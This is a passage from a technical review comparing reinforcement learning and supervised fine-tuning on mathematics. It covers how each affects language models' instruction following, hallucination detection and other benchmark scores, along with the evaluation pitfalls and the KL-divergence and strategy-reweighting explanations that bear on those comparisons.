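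Another approach is to compare the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer, as Cheng, Huang and colleagues did for MC-TACO. This avoids unreadable answers because the model doesn't have to write anything, but the template can still shift the probabilities, and a model can favour one answer every time. In Huan and colleagues' results, two models scored 33.9 on MC-TACO and two others scored 66.1. MC-TACO asks for yes-or-no judgments and these scores add up to exactly 100, so probably two models always gave one answer and the other two always gave the opposite answer. The base model scored 67.7, barely better than 66.1.

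Thinking mode can make an even larger difference. Qwen3 models write a chain of thought by default, and users can switch it off through the chat template, as the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains. These are two sets of IFEval scores for the released Qwen3-14B, both from strict instruction-level checks and greedy decoding:

| Mode | Huan and colleagues | Senthil Kumar |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 42.9 | 82.1 |
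| No thinking | 90.5 | 82.7 |

When Senthil Kumar removed the chain of thought before running the checks, the apparent drop in scores from thinking almost disappeared. If Huan and colleagues' software graded the reasoning as part of the answer, that could explain most of the difference. In August 2025, EleutherAI, which maintains lm-evaluation-harness, added an option to strip reasoning text (*lm-eval v0.4.9.1 Release Notes*, 2025).

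Removing the reasoning doesn't fix every answer, however. Huan and colleagues show one SFT model's response to a request for a resignation email, which opens with "Okay, so I need to write an email to my boss", repeats itself for more than 3,000 tokens and never produces a finished email. The model did fail this prompt, but because it got stuck in a loop rather than because it misunderstood a constraint.

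Length limits can also cause failures, and these limits vary widely. Cheng, Huang and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens on many tests, while *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* allowed 2,048 on IFEval. NVIDIA's *Remove Reasoning Traces* documentation describes a simple check that counts how many responses started a chain of thought and how many finished it.

Scores near zero need careful interpretation. Both SFT models in Cheng, Huang and colleagues' study scored 0.0 on HaluEval. Its questions have two possible answers, so guessing should get about half right. To score 0.0 with readable answers, a model would have to pick the wrong one every time, which would require telling right from wrong. More likely, the scoring software found no readable answers. The RL model's HaluEval score in the first table rose from 35.7 to 40.7, which is still below the level of guessing,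 so the gain may only mean that more answers were readable.

### What a before-and-after comparison should report

It is most useful to publish the score on every benchmark before and after training, with the number of prompts and the exact metric, so that readers can compute whichever average they prefer. Counts are even more useful. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* reports results such as 380 of 541 prompts, which makes clear what its percentages mean. A paired comparison also needs the number of prompts that changed from pass to fail and from fail to pass.

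Researchers should run both versions of the model with the same software, judge and rules for extracting answers, and report the chat template, thinking mode, decoding settings and token limit. Identical settings aren't always fair, because a base model may need a different prompt to show what it can do. Testing the base model with and without the template would show how much of a gain could come from format alone. Researchers should also report the share of responses that were cut off, unreadable or refusals, and include some full responses from before and after training.

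Researchers can test the comparison procedure itself with little compute. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test, in which researchers compare two samples of answers from the same model. If the procedure finds a clear difference between them, it can't be trusted to measure the effect of training. Repeating the training with different random seeds takes more compute, but it is the only direct way to find out whether a gain or loss comes from the training method or is specific to one run.

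Researchers who want to claim that training did no harm need to decide, before seeing the results, how large a loss they would tolerate. With the interval from the Qwen3-14B example, −3.2 to +2.1 points, they could rule out a loss of more than four points but not a loss of three.

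## Training on mathematics alone: gains and losses on other tasks

The two groups that reported different base scores for Qwen3-14B-Base each trained it on mathematics by RL and by SFT on a stronger model's solutions. Both found that SFT hurt performance on other tasks far more than RL did. They disagree about whether RL hurt instruction following at all.

### Two studies of one base model

Huan and colleagues published first, in July 2025. They assembled about 47,000 math problems, taking the easier ones from the DeepScaleR collection and the harder ones from SimpleRL. For RL, they used GRPO with a correctness reward and no KL penalty. Training ran for 140 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem, or about 1.1 million attempts in total. They also trained two SFT models, one with a chain of thought and one without. For the training data, they had a larger model, Qwen3-32B,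 solve the same problems and kept the solutions that ended in the right answer.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues followed in October 2026 with a study that used 48,000 problems from the same dataset. Their RL recipe was almost the same but ran for 200 steps. They trained their SFT model on 40,000 correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. They also repeated both kinds of training on Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had already tuned to follow instructions.

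These are some of the Qwen model's scores. The SFT columns show scores for the models trained on chain-of-thought solutions.

| Benchmark | Huan and colleagues: before | RL | SFT | Cheng and colleagues: before | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 53.6 | 1.6 |
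| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 50.0 | 63.5 | 66.7 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 87.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 |

### SFT on a teacher's solutions

SFT lowered IFEval scores by 27 points in the first study and 44 in the second. Long chains of thought can't be the only reason, because the SFT model trained on solutions without them did just as badly, scoring 41.4 on IFEval and 3.3 on HaluEval.

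SFT did help with some tasks outside mathematics. In the second study, it raised the Qwen model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 42.4 to 56.1, while RL raised it only to 47.3. But the Qwen SFT model improved on just four of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and got worse on the other ten, and the Gemma SFT model got worse on all 14.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen lost less because its teacher was another Qwen model, whose ways of solving problems were already familiar to it. The GPQA-Diamond scores fit this, since Gemma fell from 38.1 to 32.8 after training on the same solutions. Other scores fit it less well, because the two SFT models finished in almost the same place:

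| Benchmark | Qwen: before | Qwen: SFT | Gemma: before | Gemma: SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 66.2 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 23.9 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 0.0 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 1.6 | 52.3 | 1.6 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 67.4 |

Gemma lost more on HaluEval and CoQA because it started with higher scores and the two models ended with similar ones. Different models are unlikely to score so similarly unless they share a fault, such as the unreadable answers that probably explain the zeros on HaluEval. Such a fault would also matter to users, but it would not mean that the models had lost the ability to answer.

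### The conflict over RL

In the first study, RL raised IFEval by 0.8 points and HaluEval by 5.0. In the second, it lowered IFEval by 6.6 points and HaluEval by 6.7. The IFEval drop is around three times the typical error for a before-and-after comparison, so the choice of prompts probably didn't cause it.

Different starting scores don't explain the conflict either, because most of the difference in IFEval scores appears after training, when one RL model scored 70.0 and the other 59.6.

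The first model kept its IFEval score and also improved more in mathematics. It gained 43 points on AIME 2024, while the second model gained 19 in more steps. Neither paper explains the difference. The groups used different evaluation procedures. Each also reports only one run per method, so an unusual run in either study could be responsible.

On Gemma, RL barely changed IFEval, which went from 69.3 to 68.1. But it didn't teach Gemma much mathematics either, with gains of 2.0 points on MATH500 and 2.5 on AIME 2024. The small change on IFEval is therefore weak evidence that instruction-tuned models are safe from losses. Some of Gemma's other scores changed much more, and often in the opposite direction from Qwen's:

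| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen: change after RL | Gemma: change after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| ACPBench | Planning | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ToolUse | Calling software tools | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| IFEval | Written constraints | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| HaluEval | Spotting made-up content | −6.7 | −1.0 |
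| WildGuardTest | Safety | −7.7 | −1.2 |
| WildJailbreak | Safety | −8.4 | −1.7 |

Both models scored lower on the last four benchmarks, though Gemma's losses are small enough to be noise. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's RL data didn't help it follow constraints, and its IFEval score fell further, to 56.7.

The large gains on CoQA may come largely from shorter answers. Cheng and colleagues scored it with F1, which rewards overlap with a short reference answer and penalizes extra words. If the reference is two words long and a model includes both in a 30-word reply, its F1 is only 12.5 out of 100. The Qwen base model scored 11.8, so many of its replies may already have contained the right answer along with other text.

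Cheng and colleagues also looked at individual failures, including one on a ToolUse prompt for five facts about axolotls. The base model wrote a single correct tool call. The RL model wrote the same call, but then added a request for the tool's output, made up further turns of the conversation and repeated the call, so the grader marked its response wrong.

In one HaluEval question, the models had to judge an answer saying that *First for Women* started before *Arthur's Magazine*, although the background text dated *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844–1846. The base model correctly rejected the answer, but the RL model accepted it. Both replies were in the right format, so the RL model misjudged the answer rather than failing on format. But one example can't show how much of the overall drop came from such errors, especially since even the base model scored below chance.

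### Other models and smaller studies

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 released models, many of them tuned for reasoning. Their summary is that RL models transfer their gains better than SFT models, as measured by the Transferability Index. Some of the IFEval scores complicate this:

| Model | Tuned by | Started from | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-SimpleRL | RL | base model | 33.1 | 36.0 |
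| SimpleRL-7B | RL | base model | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| SimpleRL-14B | RL | base model | 57.2 | 63.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL | base model | 83.8 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT | base model | 32.2 | 46.3 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | SFT | instruction-tuned model | 80.0 | 47.7 |
| S1.1-32B | SFT | instruction-tuned model | 79.1 | 52.8 |
| LIMO-32B | SFT | instruction-tuned model | 79.1 | 75.9 |

DAPO-Qwen-32B lost 24 points after RL, and a DeepSeek model gained 14 after SFT. The starting score seems to matter. Most of the RL models began as base models that followed few constraints, so their scores could not fall far, while most of the SFT models began with scores near 80. The one RL model that started above 80 lost about as much as many of the SFT models. Because their starting scores differed, the released models are much weaker evidence about RL and SFT than the two controlled studies.

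The amount of SFT data doesn't determine the outcome either. LIMO-32B and S1.1-32B started from the same model and trained on 817 and 1,000 examples, but one lost 3 points on IFEval and the other lost 26. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, found that LIMO outscored its starting model on other reasoning tests, with relative gains of 10.2% on GPQA and 11.8% on LogiQA, a logic test. Models trained to imitate long solutions also wrote longer answers in other subjects, which helps with hard science questions but may not help when a user asks for three bullet points.

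When Zhou, Xu and colleagues added short worked solutions to the conversation data for a Mistral model, the model improved on two of eight general reasoning tests and got worse on six.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained four small instruction-tuned models on Countdown, an arithmetic task. They then measured the average loss on IFEval, general knowledge, mathematics and two safety tests. These are the results for the two larger models:

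| Model | Training | Gain on Countdown | Average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SFT | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | RL | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative loss means a small gain. The model learned more with RL and showed no loss on average, though a gain in mathematics could have offset a loss on IFEval in that average.

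In both 14B studies, the learning rate for SFT was 50 times that for RL. A high learning rate can cause forgetting by itself, so the comparison may have been unfair to SFT. To address this, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of copies of a 3B Qwen model with different settings and compared the best results for each method. On mathematics, one of their tasks, RL improved performance with almost no change in the average of six other benchmarks, including IFEval. With SFT, even small gains in mathematics came with sharp losses on those benchmarks, so learning rate alone doesn't explain the advantage of RL.

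### How far training moves the model

One proposed explanation is that RL changes the model less. Huan and colleagues compared their trained models with the base model in three ways.

They first measured KL divergence. On IFEval prompts it was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the SFT model without a chain of thought, about 15 times as much. On MATH500 the figures were 0.084 and 0.372. Both kinds of training changed the model's behaviour more on mathematics than on IFEval, but SFT changed it more on IFEval than RL did on mathematics.

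They next had each trained model write answers and checked where the base model would have ranked each chosen token. The average difference in rank was 0.98 for RL and 10.6 for SFT without a chain of thought. In the resignation email from the previous section, the RL model made 14 choices that the base model would have ranked differently, including the angle brackets that the prompt required. The SFT model with a chain of thought made 158, many of them words like "wait" and "alternatively". It wrote far more text, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

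The third measurement used hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. Huan and colleagues reduced these to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They averaged the positions over all layers and measured the distance between the base model's average and the trained model's. The RL model moved least, but the distances are a poor guide to the losses:

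| Model | Hidden-state shift on the four "non-reasoning" tests | Average score on those tests |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 36.9 | 53.2 |
| SFT with chain of thought | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| SFT without chain of thought | 113.7 | 29.0 |

The first two models shifted by almost the same amount, but their scores are 32 points apart. The third shifted three times as much as the second and scored higher. Among the released models, DAPO-Qwen-32B shifted by only 1.1 on these tests but lost 24 points on IFEval. The KL measurements fit the results better, but the paper gives exact figures for only two models, too few to establish a general relationship.

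### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this relationship more thoroughly, starting with a small image classifier that they could retrain many times. They first trained it to recognise clothing and handwritten digits. For digits, any answer of the right parity counted as correct, such as labelling a 4 as an 8. They then trained it further on digits only and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

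Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured on the digits. One simple curve based on KL fit both RL and SFT and explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the network's weights or internal activations explained between 34% and 58%. For language models, KL explained 71%. Researchers can measure KL on the new task without knowing which old tasks might suffer.

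A small example shows why RL tends to keep this divergence low. Suppose the original network is given a picture of a 4 and assigns a probability of 40% to the label 4, 20% to 8 and 40% to 9, where both 4 and 8 count as correct. The network can become fully correct by dropping 9 and scaling up the other two in proportion, to 67% and 33%. Its divergence from the original is then $\ln(1/0.6)\approx0.51$. An SFT dataset might instead label every such picture as 8. Training on it would make the network just as accurate, but the divergence would be $\ln(1/0.2)\approx1.61$.

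RL samples the model's own answers and reinforces the correct ones, so it tends towards the first solution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this solution diverges least from the original model of any fully correct one. They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient RL, which includes GRPO, converges to the closest solution the model can represent. The proof uses the same direction of KL divergence as the penalty in the RL objective, but in the experiment the opposite direction predicted forgetting slightly better, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 against 0.93.

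If low divergence protects old skills, SFT with the right labels should preserve them as well as RL does. In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which fully correct labels had the smallest divergence and used them for SFT. The network forgot even less than with RL.

They also checked whether RL's advantage came from learning on-policy or from lowering the probability of wrong answers. On a chemistry task, they compared four methods:

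| Method | On-policy | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | yes | yes | low |
| Reinforcing correct answers only | yes | no | low |
| SimPO, a form of preference training | no | yes | high |
| SFT | no | no | high |

The models kept their other skills because they learned on-policy, a conclusion Chen and colleagues also reached through different experiments. In most of those experiments, GRPO preserved other skills about as well without a KL penalty as with one. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler RL algorithm, learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little.

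One result from Chen and colleagues is harder to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. After SFT on correct answers sampled from the starting model, the model forgot a lot. According to the proof, these answers come from exactly the distribution closest to the starting model, so it should have forgotten very little. The SFT run may have gone past that distribution by memorizing particular answers, since a lower learning rate reduced both the forgetting and the gains. Chen and colleagues also report that KL and forgetting weren't always linked in their experiments.

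They explain differently why RL preserves old skills. They treat the model's behaviour as a probability curve with two peaks, one for old skills and one for the new task. SFT penalizes the model for giving too little probability to any of the teacher's answers. In their simulation, this spread out the new-task peak and pulled probability away from the old-skills peak. RL moved the new-task peak into place and left the old-skills peak almost unchanged. When they gave the model only one peak, RL caused slightly more forgetting than SFT, so the explanation depends on old and new skills starting out fairly separate.

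The conflict between the two 14B studies would be a good test of the KL explanation. If that explanation is right, the RL model that lost six points on IFEval should have moved further from its base model on mathematics than the one that lost nothing. Cheng and colleagues don't report a KL divergence for their model, so this is unknown.

### Reweighting the strategies a model already has

Cheng and colleagues propose instead that RL changes how often a model uses each of its problem-solving strategies. For each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and coding, they collected 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the RL model. Another language model then grouped the answers by strategy. The base model used an average of 3.24 strategies per question, and the RL model used 2.66.

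On one coding problem, eight of the base model's answers used binary search, six compared every pair of numbers, and two sorted the positions by value. All 16 of the RL model's answers used binary search.

About 13% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The base model may still use some of these strategies, but rarely. If it uses a strategy 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that none of its 16 answers will use it.

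The theory splits an answer into two stages. Given a prompt $x$, the model first picks a strategy $s$ and then writes an answer $y$:

$$\pi(s,y\mid x)=\pi(s\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,s)$$

Each prompt has a set $V(x)$ of valid strategies, which can lead to a correct answer. RL on a training problem $x_i$ makes all its valid strategies more likely. The effect carries over to a new prompt $x'$ to the extent that the model represents the two prompts similarly. The theory expresses this as an overlap $c(x',x_i)$, which is zero if the prompts have nothing in common. The total support for a strategy on the new prompt is

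$$\text{support}(s)=\sum_i c(x',x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{s\in V(x_i)\}$$

Let $F$ be the set of strategies with the highest support. If training continues until it converges, with a KL penalty close to zero, the model uses only strategies in $F$ and keeps their original proportions. Its chance of choosing a valid strategy on the new prompt becomes

$$P_{\text{RL}}(\text{valid}\mid x')=\frac{\pi_0(F\cap V\mid x')}{\pi_0(F\mid x')}$$

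where $\pi_0$ is the model before RL. The numerator is the original probability of strategies that are both favoured by training and valid for the new task, and the denominator is the original probability of all the favoured strategies.

Suppose a model has three strategies: set up equations, list the possible cases, or write the answer straight away. Only the first two are valid on the training problems, so $F$ contains equations and cases. The model then gets two new tasks. One is a seating puzzle that it can solve only by listing cases. The other is to give four rivers in alphabetical order with no commentary, which it can do only by writing the answer straight away.

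| Task | Equations | Cases | Straight away | Valid before RL | Valid after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seating puzzle | 20% | 30% | 50% | 30% | $0.3/0.5=60\%$ |
| Four rivers | 10% | 10% | 80% | 80% | $0/0.2=0\%$ |

The same training doubles the model's success rate on the puzzle and reduces it to zero on the other task, although the model has learned no new strategy and could still write the list of rivers.

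In this theory, SFT can do more damage because it reinforces only the strategies the teacher demonstrates. If the teacher always sets up equations, the model will also stop listing cases, and its success rate on the seating puzzle will fall from 30% to zero. The success rate will instead rise to 100% if the teacher always lists cases.

A total loss is the extreme case. After a limited amount of training, the theory gives

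$$\pi_t(s\mid x')\propto\pi_0(s\mid x')\prod_i\left[\frac{\pi_t(s\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(s\mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',x_i)}$$

Suppose RL has reduced the share of training problems that the model answers straight away from 10% to 1%, and has raised the other two strategies by a tenth each. The effect on the new tasks depends on their total overlap with the training problems:

| Task | Before RL | Total overlap 0.1 | Total overlap 1 | Fully trained |
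|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seating puzzle | 30% | 34% | 55% | 60% |
| Four rivers | 80% | 76% | 27% | 0% |

With a small overlap, the changes are only a few points, like many of those in the two studies.

This example also shows a limit of using KL to predict forgetting. The divergence on the training problems is the same in both overlap columns, about 0.14 when measured in the direction that worked best in the image experiment, but the model loses 4 points on the rivers task in one case and 53 in the other. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged forgetting over several benchmarks, so their result could hold for the average even if KL does little to predict which task will get worse.

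### Assumptions and limits of the strategy theory

The theory assumes that the model has a fixed list of strategies and a fixed internal representation of each prompt, but real RL also changes how the model represents prompts. The proof treats the representations of different training problems as unrelated, though Cheng and colleagues say that it extends to any set of representations in which none is a combination of the others. It also assumes that the model can learn to answer every training problem correctly.

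The formula for valid strategies doesn't directly give a benchmark score, because a model can choose a valid strategy and still make a mistake carrying it out. To get from the formula to a score, Cheng and colleagues assume that training on mathematics doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new task.

The KL penalty also has to be tiny but not zero. According to the theory, a model trained without one eventually uses only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. Huan and colleagues used no penalty, so the formula doesn't describe where their training would have ended up, although their 140 steps may have been far too few to get there.

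The larger problem is that no one can yet use the theory to predict which benchmark scores will fall. That would require knowing a real model's strategies, which of them are valid for each prompt, and how much the prompts overlap. Cheng and colleagues don't measure this overlap. They use the theory to interpret gains and losses they have already observed, and it could explain a change in either direction. Their comparison of strategies also leaves out IFEval and HaluEval, so there is no direct evidence that a change of strategy caused the losses on those benchmarks.

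A more direct test would label the strategies in a model's IFEval answers before and after RL. If the theory is right, the lost points should come mainly from prompts where the model switched strategy, and strategies that training favours should keep roughly their original proportions.

The theory doesn't resolve the conflict between the two studies either. In the theory, transfer depends on the base model, the training data and the new task. These were almost the same in both studies, but IFEval and HaluEval scores rose in one and fell in the other. The cause is more likely something the theory leaves out, such as the details of the training run or how each group scored the answers.

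## Instruction following after training on mathematics

IFEval's prompts ask for emails, poems and summaries. Training on mathematics changes a model's behaviour most on mathematics problems, so adding a word limit to a mathematics problem may be a harder test of instruction following. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built the MathIF benchmark to test this in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. They conclude that reasoning ability and instruction following trade off, and that long chains of thought are a large part of the reason. Some of their evidence is weaker than it first appears, and results from 2026 are mixed, with some supporting their conclusions and others contradicting them.

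### Mathematics problems with constraints

MathIF has 420 prompts, each a mathematics problem with one, two or three constraints. The problems range from primary-school exercises (GSM8K) to AIME competition problems. A prompt might ask for a solution in fewer than 500 words, entirely in lowercase. The 15 types of constraint resemble IFEval's, and a program checks whether each response meets its constraints.

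MathIF's hard accuracy is the share of prompts on which the answer satisfies every constraint, like IFEval's prompt-level score. Soft accuracy is the average share of constraints satisfied per prompt. If a model satisfies the only constraint on one prompt and none of the three on another, its soft accuracy is 50%, whereas IFEval's instruction-level score would be 25%. MathIF also records whether the final answer is correct, with and without the constraints in the prompt.

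Qwen3-14B had the best hard accuracy of 23 reasoning models in May 2025, at 50.7%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Hard accuracy | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 72.6 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.1 | 59.8 | 36.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 9.0 | 46.9 | 37.1 |

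Most models solved fewer problems when the prompt included constraints, which Fu and colleagues read as a sign of the trade-off. But the models that complied most didn't lose the most correctness. Qwen3-32B complied about twice as often as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, yet its correctness fell by only 2.6 points, compared with 23.3 for the DeepSeek model.

They also sorted the answers of four weaker models by whether they were correct and whether they followed the instructions. Answers that were both correct and compliant were rarer than answers that were only one of the two, and they take this to mean that models sacrifice one goal for the other. Low scores would produce the same pattern even if models made no such sacrifice. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32.1% of the problems and complied on 27.9%. If correctness and compliance were unrelated, 9% of its answers would be both correct and compliant,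 23% only correct and 19% only compliant.

### The training experiment

Comparing a model with itself before and after training is a better test. Fu and colleagues started from four Qwen2.5 models and used about 40,000 problems from the DeepScaleR collection. They trained one copy of each model by SFT on 18,000 correct solutions from a larger model, QwQ-32B, a second by the same SFT followed by RL, and a third by RL alone, with GRPO and a correctness reward. A variant of the third added a small format reward of 0.1 for including the markers that separate the model's reasoning from its answer.

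For Qwen2.5-7B, RL alone raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 13.6% to 28.4%. Its hard accuracy on MathIF fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. The published percentages for all four models correspond to these numbers of fully compliant answers, out of 420:

| Starting model | Before | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL only | RL with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42 | 33 | 33 | 40 | 46 |
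| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 33 | 32 | 44 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39 | 33 | 30 | 35 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41 | 34 | 36 | 33 | 33 |

The error on these differences is six to eight prompts by Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B lost 23 prompts under RL, about three times that error, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the loss. The other three RL-only losses, of two, four and eight prompts, could easily be noise. All 12 runs without the format reward ended below their starting point, which is some evidence of a real decline, though weaker because the runs share starting models and test prompts.

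The small losses may also be due to low starting scores. As on IFEval, a model that ignored every constraint would still pass some prompts by accident. Most of the trained models finished with 30 to 36 passes regardless of their training, which suggests that this floor is near that range. Three of the four models started only a little above it. An experiment on models that already follow instructions well would be much more informative.

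The format reward brought Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score back to 14.5%, but its mathematics score was 24.8% instead of 28.4%. The reward did not help the two models already specialised in mathematics. Marking off the reasoning may help a model apply the requirements specific to the answer. The score may also rise simply because the checks cover less text, and a short answer is easier to keep free of commas than a long derivation.

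### Does longer reasoning cause the failures?

By the time a reasoning model starts its answer, the user's constraint may be thousands of tokens back. Fu and colleagues suggest that this distance weakens the model's attention to the constraint.

Three models' answers were first sorted into six groups by the length of the chain of thought, and compliance fell as length rose. Problem difficulty could explain this correlation, since hard problems need longer reasoning and Qwen3-32B complied on 73.3% of GSM8K prompts but only 18.3% of AIME prompts. The output limit of 16,384 tokens may also have cut off some of the longest attempts. Comparing long and short attempts at the same prompt would remove most of the effect of difficulty.

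The next experiment changed the length of the reasoning directly. Each time DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop reasoning, the researchers added the word "Wait", which made it continue. Soft accuracy on the GSM8K problems fell steadily as they raised the number of interruptions from two to eight. Because the model and the prompts stayed the same, this tests whether longer reasoning causes the drop. However, the experiment forced a very small model to continue after it had already finished, and reasoning that is long because the problem needs it may do less harm.

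Fu and colleagues then trained the same model further with RL, using different limits on response length. Responses over the limit received no reward.

| Limit during RL (tokens) | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this RL | 17.1 | 36.6 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | 19.0 | 39.9 | 28.7 |
| 2,000 | 16.4 | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| 4,000 | 16.9 | 35.9 | 40.0 |
| 8,000 | 14.3 | 34.1 | 39.8 |

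This experiment also tests causation, but it tests the effect of the limit rather than of length alone. A tight limit removes the reward from problems that need long solutions, so the four models learned from different problems and ended up with different mathematical ability. Hard accuracy differs by 20 prompts between the first and last limits, with one training run for each. The middle rows don't look much like a trade-off either, since raising the limit from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens added almost four points in mathematics without lowering hard accuracy.

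Finally, they repeated the constraint at the end of the chain of thought, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, a gain of 65 prompts, but its correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The reminder clearly helped this model follow constraints. It is less clear that it helped by shortening the distance between the constraint and the answer, because repeating an instruction could help wherever the second copy goes. Putting both copies before the reasoning would control for this.

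The model had already done its reasoning when the reminder appeared, so less reasoning can't explain the loss of correctness. The model may have reconsidered a solution it had already reached, or written the answer in a form that satisfied the constraint but that the answer checker marked wrong. The tradeoff was much worse for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which lost 21.9 points of correctness and gained 0.9 in soft accuracy with the same reminder.

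Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested the effect of reasoning outside mathematics by asking models to think step by step before answering IFEval's prompts. All but one of the models in their main comparison did worse. Llama 3 8B's instruction-level accuracy fell from 75.2% to 59.0% under loose checks. They read the answers and found that reasoning helped with strict formats and unusual keyword requirements. It hurt when the model concentrated on content and forgot a simple rule, or added a helpful remark that broke one, such as an English translation in an answer meant to be entirely in another language.

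Li and colleagues also measured a model's attention to the constraint while it writes its answer, and found that it was lower after reasoning. This fits the distance explanation, but the drop would probably occur even if that explanation were wrong. Attention weights add up to one, so a few thousand extra tokens of reasoning leave a smaller share for everything before them, including parts of the prompt that the model handles well.

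Models that have been through RL for reasoning lose much less. In the same study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without its thinking mode and 90.2% with it. Senthil Kumar compared Qwen3-14B in its two modes and found a difference of three prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes a post-training recipe, reports higher scores in thinking mode on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFBench, where the model reached 83.1% after RL on written constraints. Long reasoning is therefore compatible with precise instruction following, at least when training has rewarded both.

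### Constraints on the reasoning itself

A user may also want to control the chain of thought, for instance to read it in French or to keep it short. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contains 300 prompts that each put one of six types of constraint on the reasoning: a specified language, a word limit, a closing disclaimer, JSON format, capital letters only, or no commas. When asked to add 10 and 5 with under five words of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 began by discussing the word limit and then answered 15.

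Six open models followed constraints on their reasoning 15.6% of the time on average. They complied 57.3% of the time when the same constraints applied to an explanation in the visible response. None of the models ever reasoned in JSON or in capitals. Their scores on language constraints look better, but 14 of those 52 prompts require English, so a model that always reasons in English would score 27%.

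The models followed instructions less often on problem sources where they also got fewer answers right. The correlation between compliance and accuracy averaged 0.78, and it stayed positive for every model after Kwon and colleagues controlled for the length of the reasoning. This suggests that length doesn't fully explain the pattern, but the evidence is weak because each correlation uses only five problem sources.

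ReasonIF suggests that RL with correctness rewards may be to blame for poor instruction following, because these rewards depend little on the reasoning text. That is plausible, but the paper compares finished models, so it can't show what RL changed.

### Higher averages, fewer prompts within reach

A study from August 2026 does compare models before and after RL on mathematics, and it finds a gain and a loss on the same benchmark. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two models on 7,500 problems and then sampled 32 answers to every prompt in IFEval and IFBench. They report the average pass rate and the share of prompts with at least one pass in 32 attempts. These are the changes in percentage points:

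| Starting model | Benchmark | Average pass rate | At least one pass in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

Suppose a model passes one prompt on 60% of attempts and another on 10%, for an average of 35%. In 32 attempts at each, it will almost certainly pass the first at least once and has a 97% chance of passing the second at least once. If training moves the two rates to 100% and 0%, the average rises to 50%, but the model now never passes the second prompt. Wei and colleagues found this kind of change in their data, where prompts that used to have mixed results moved towards constant success or constant failure.

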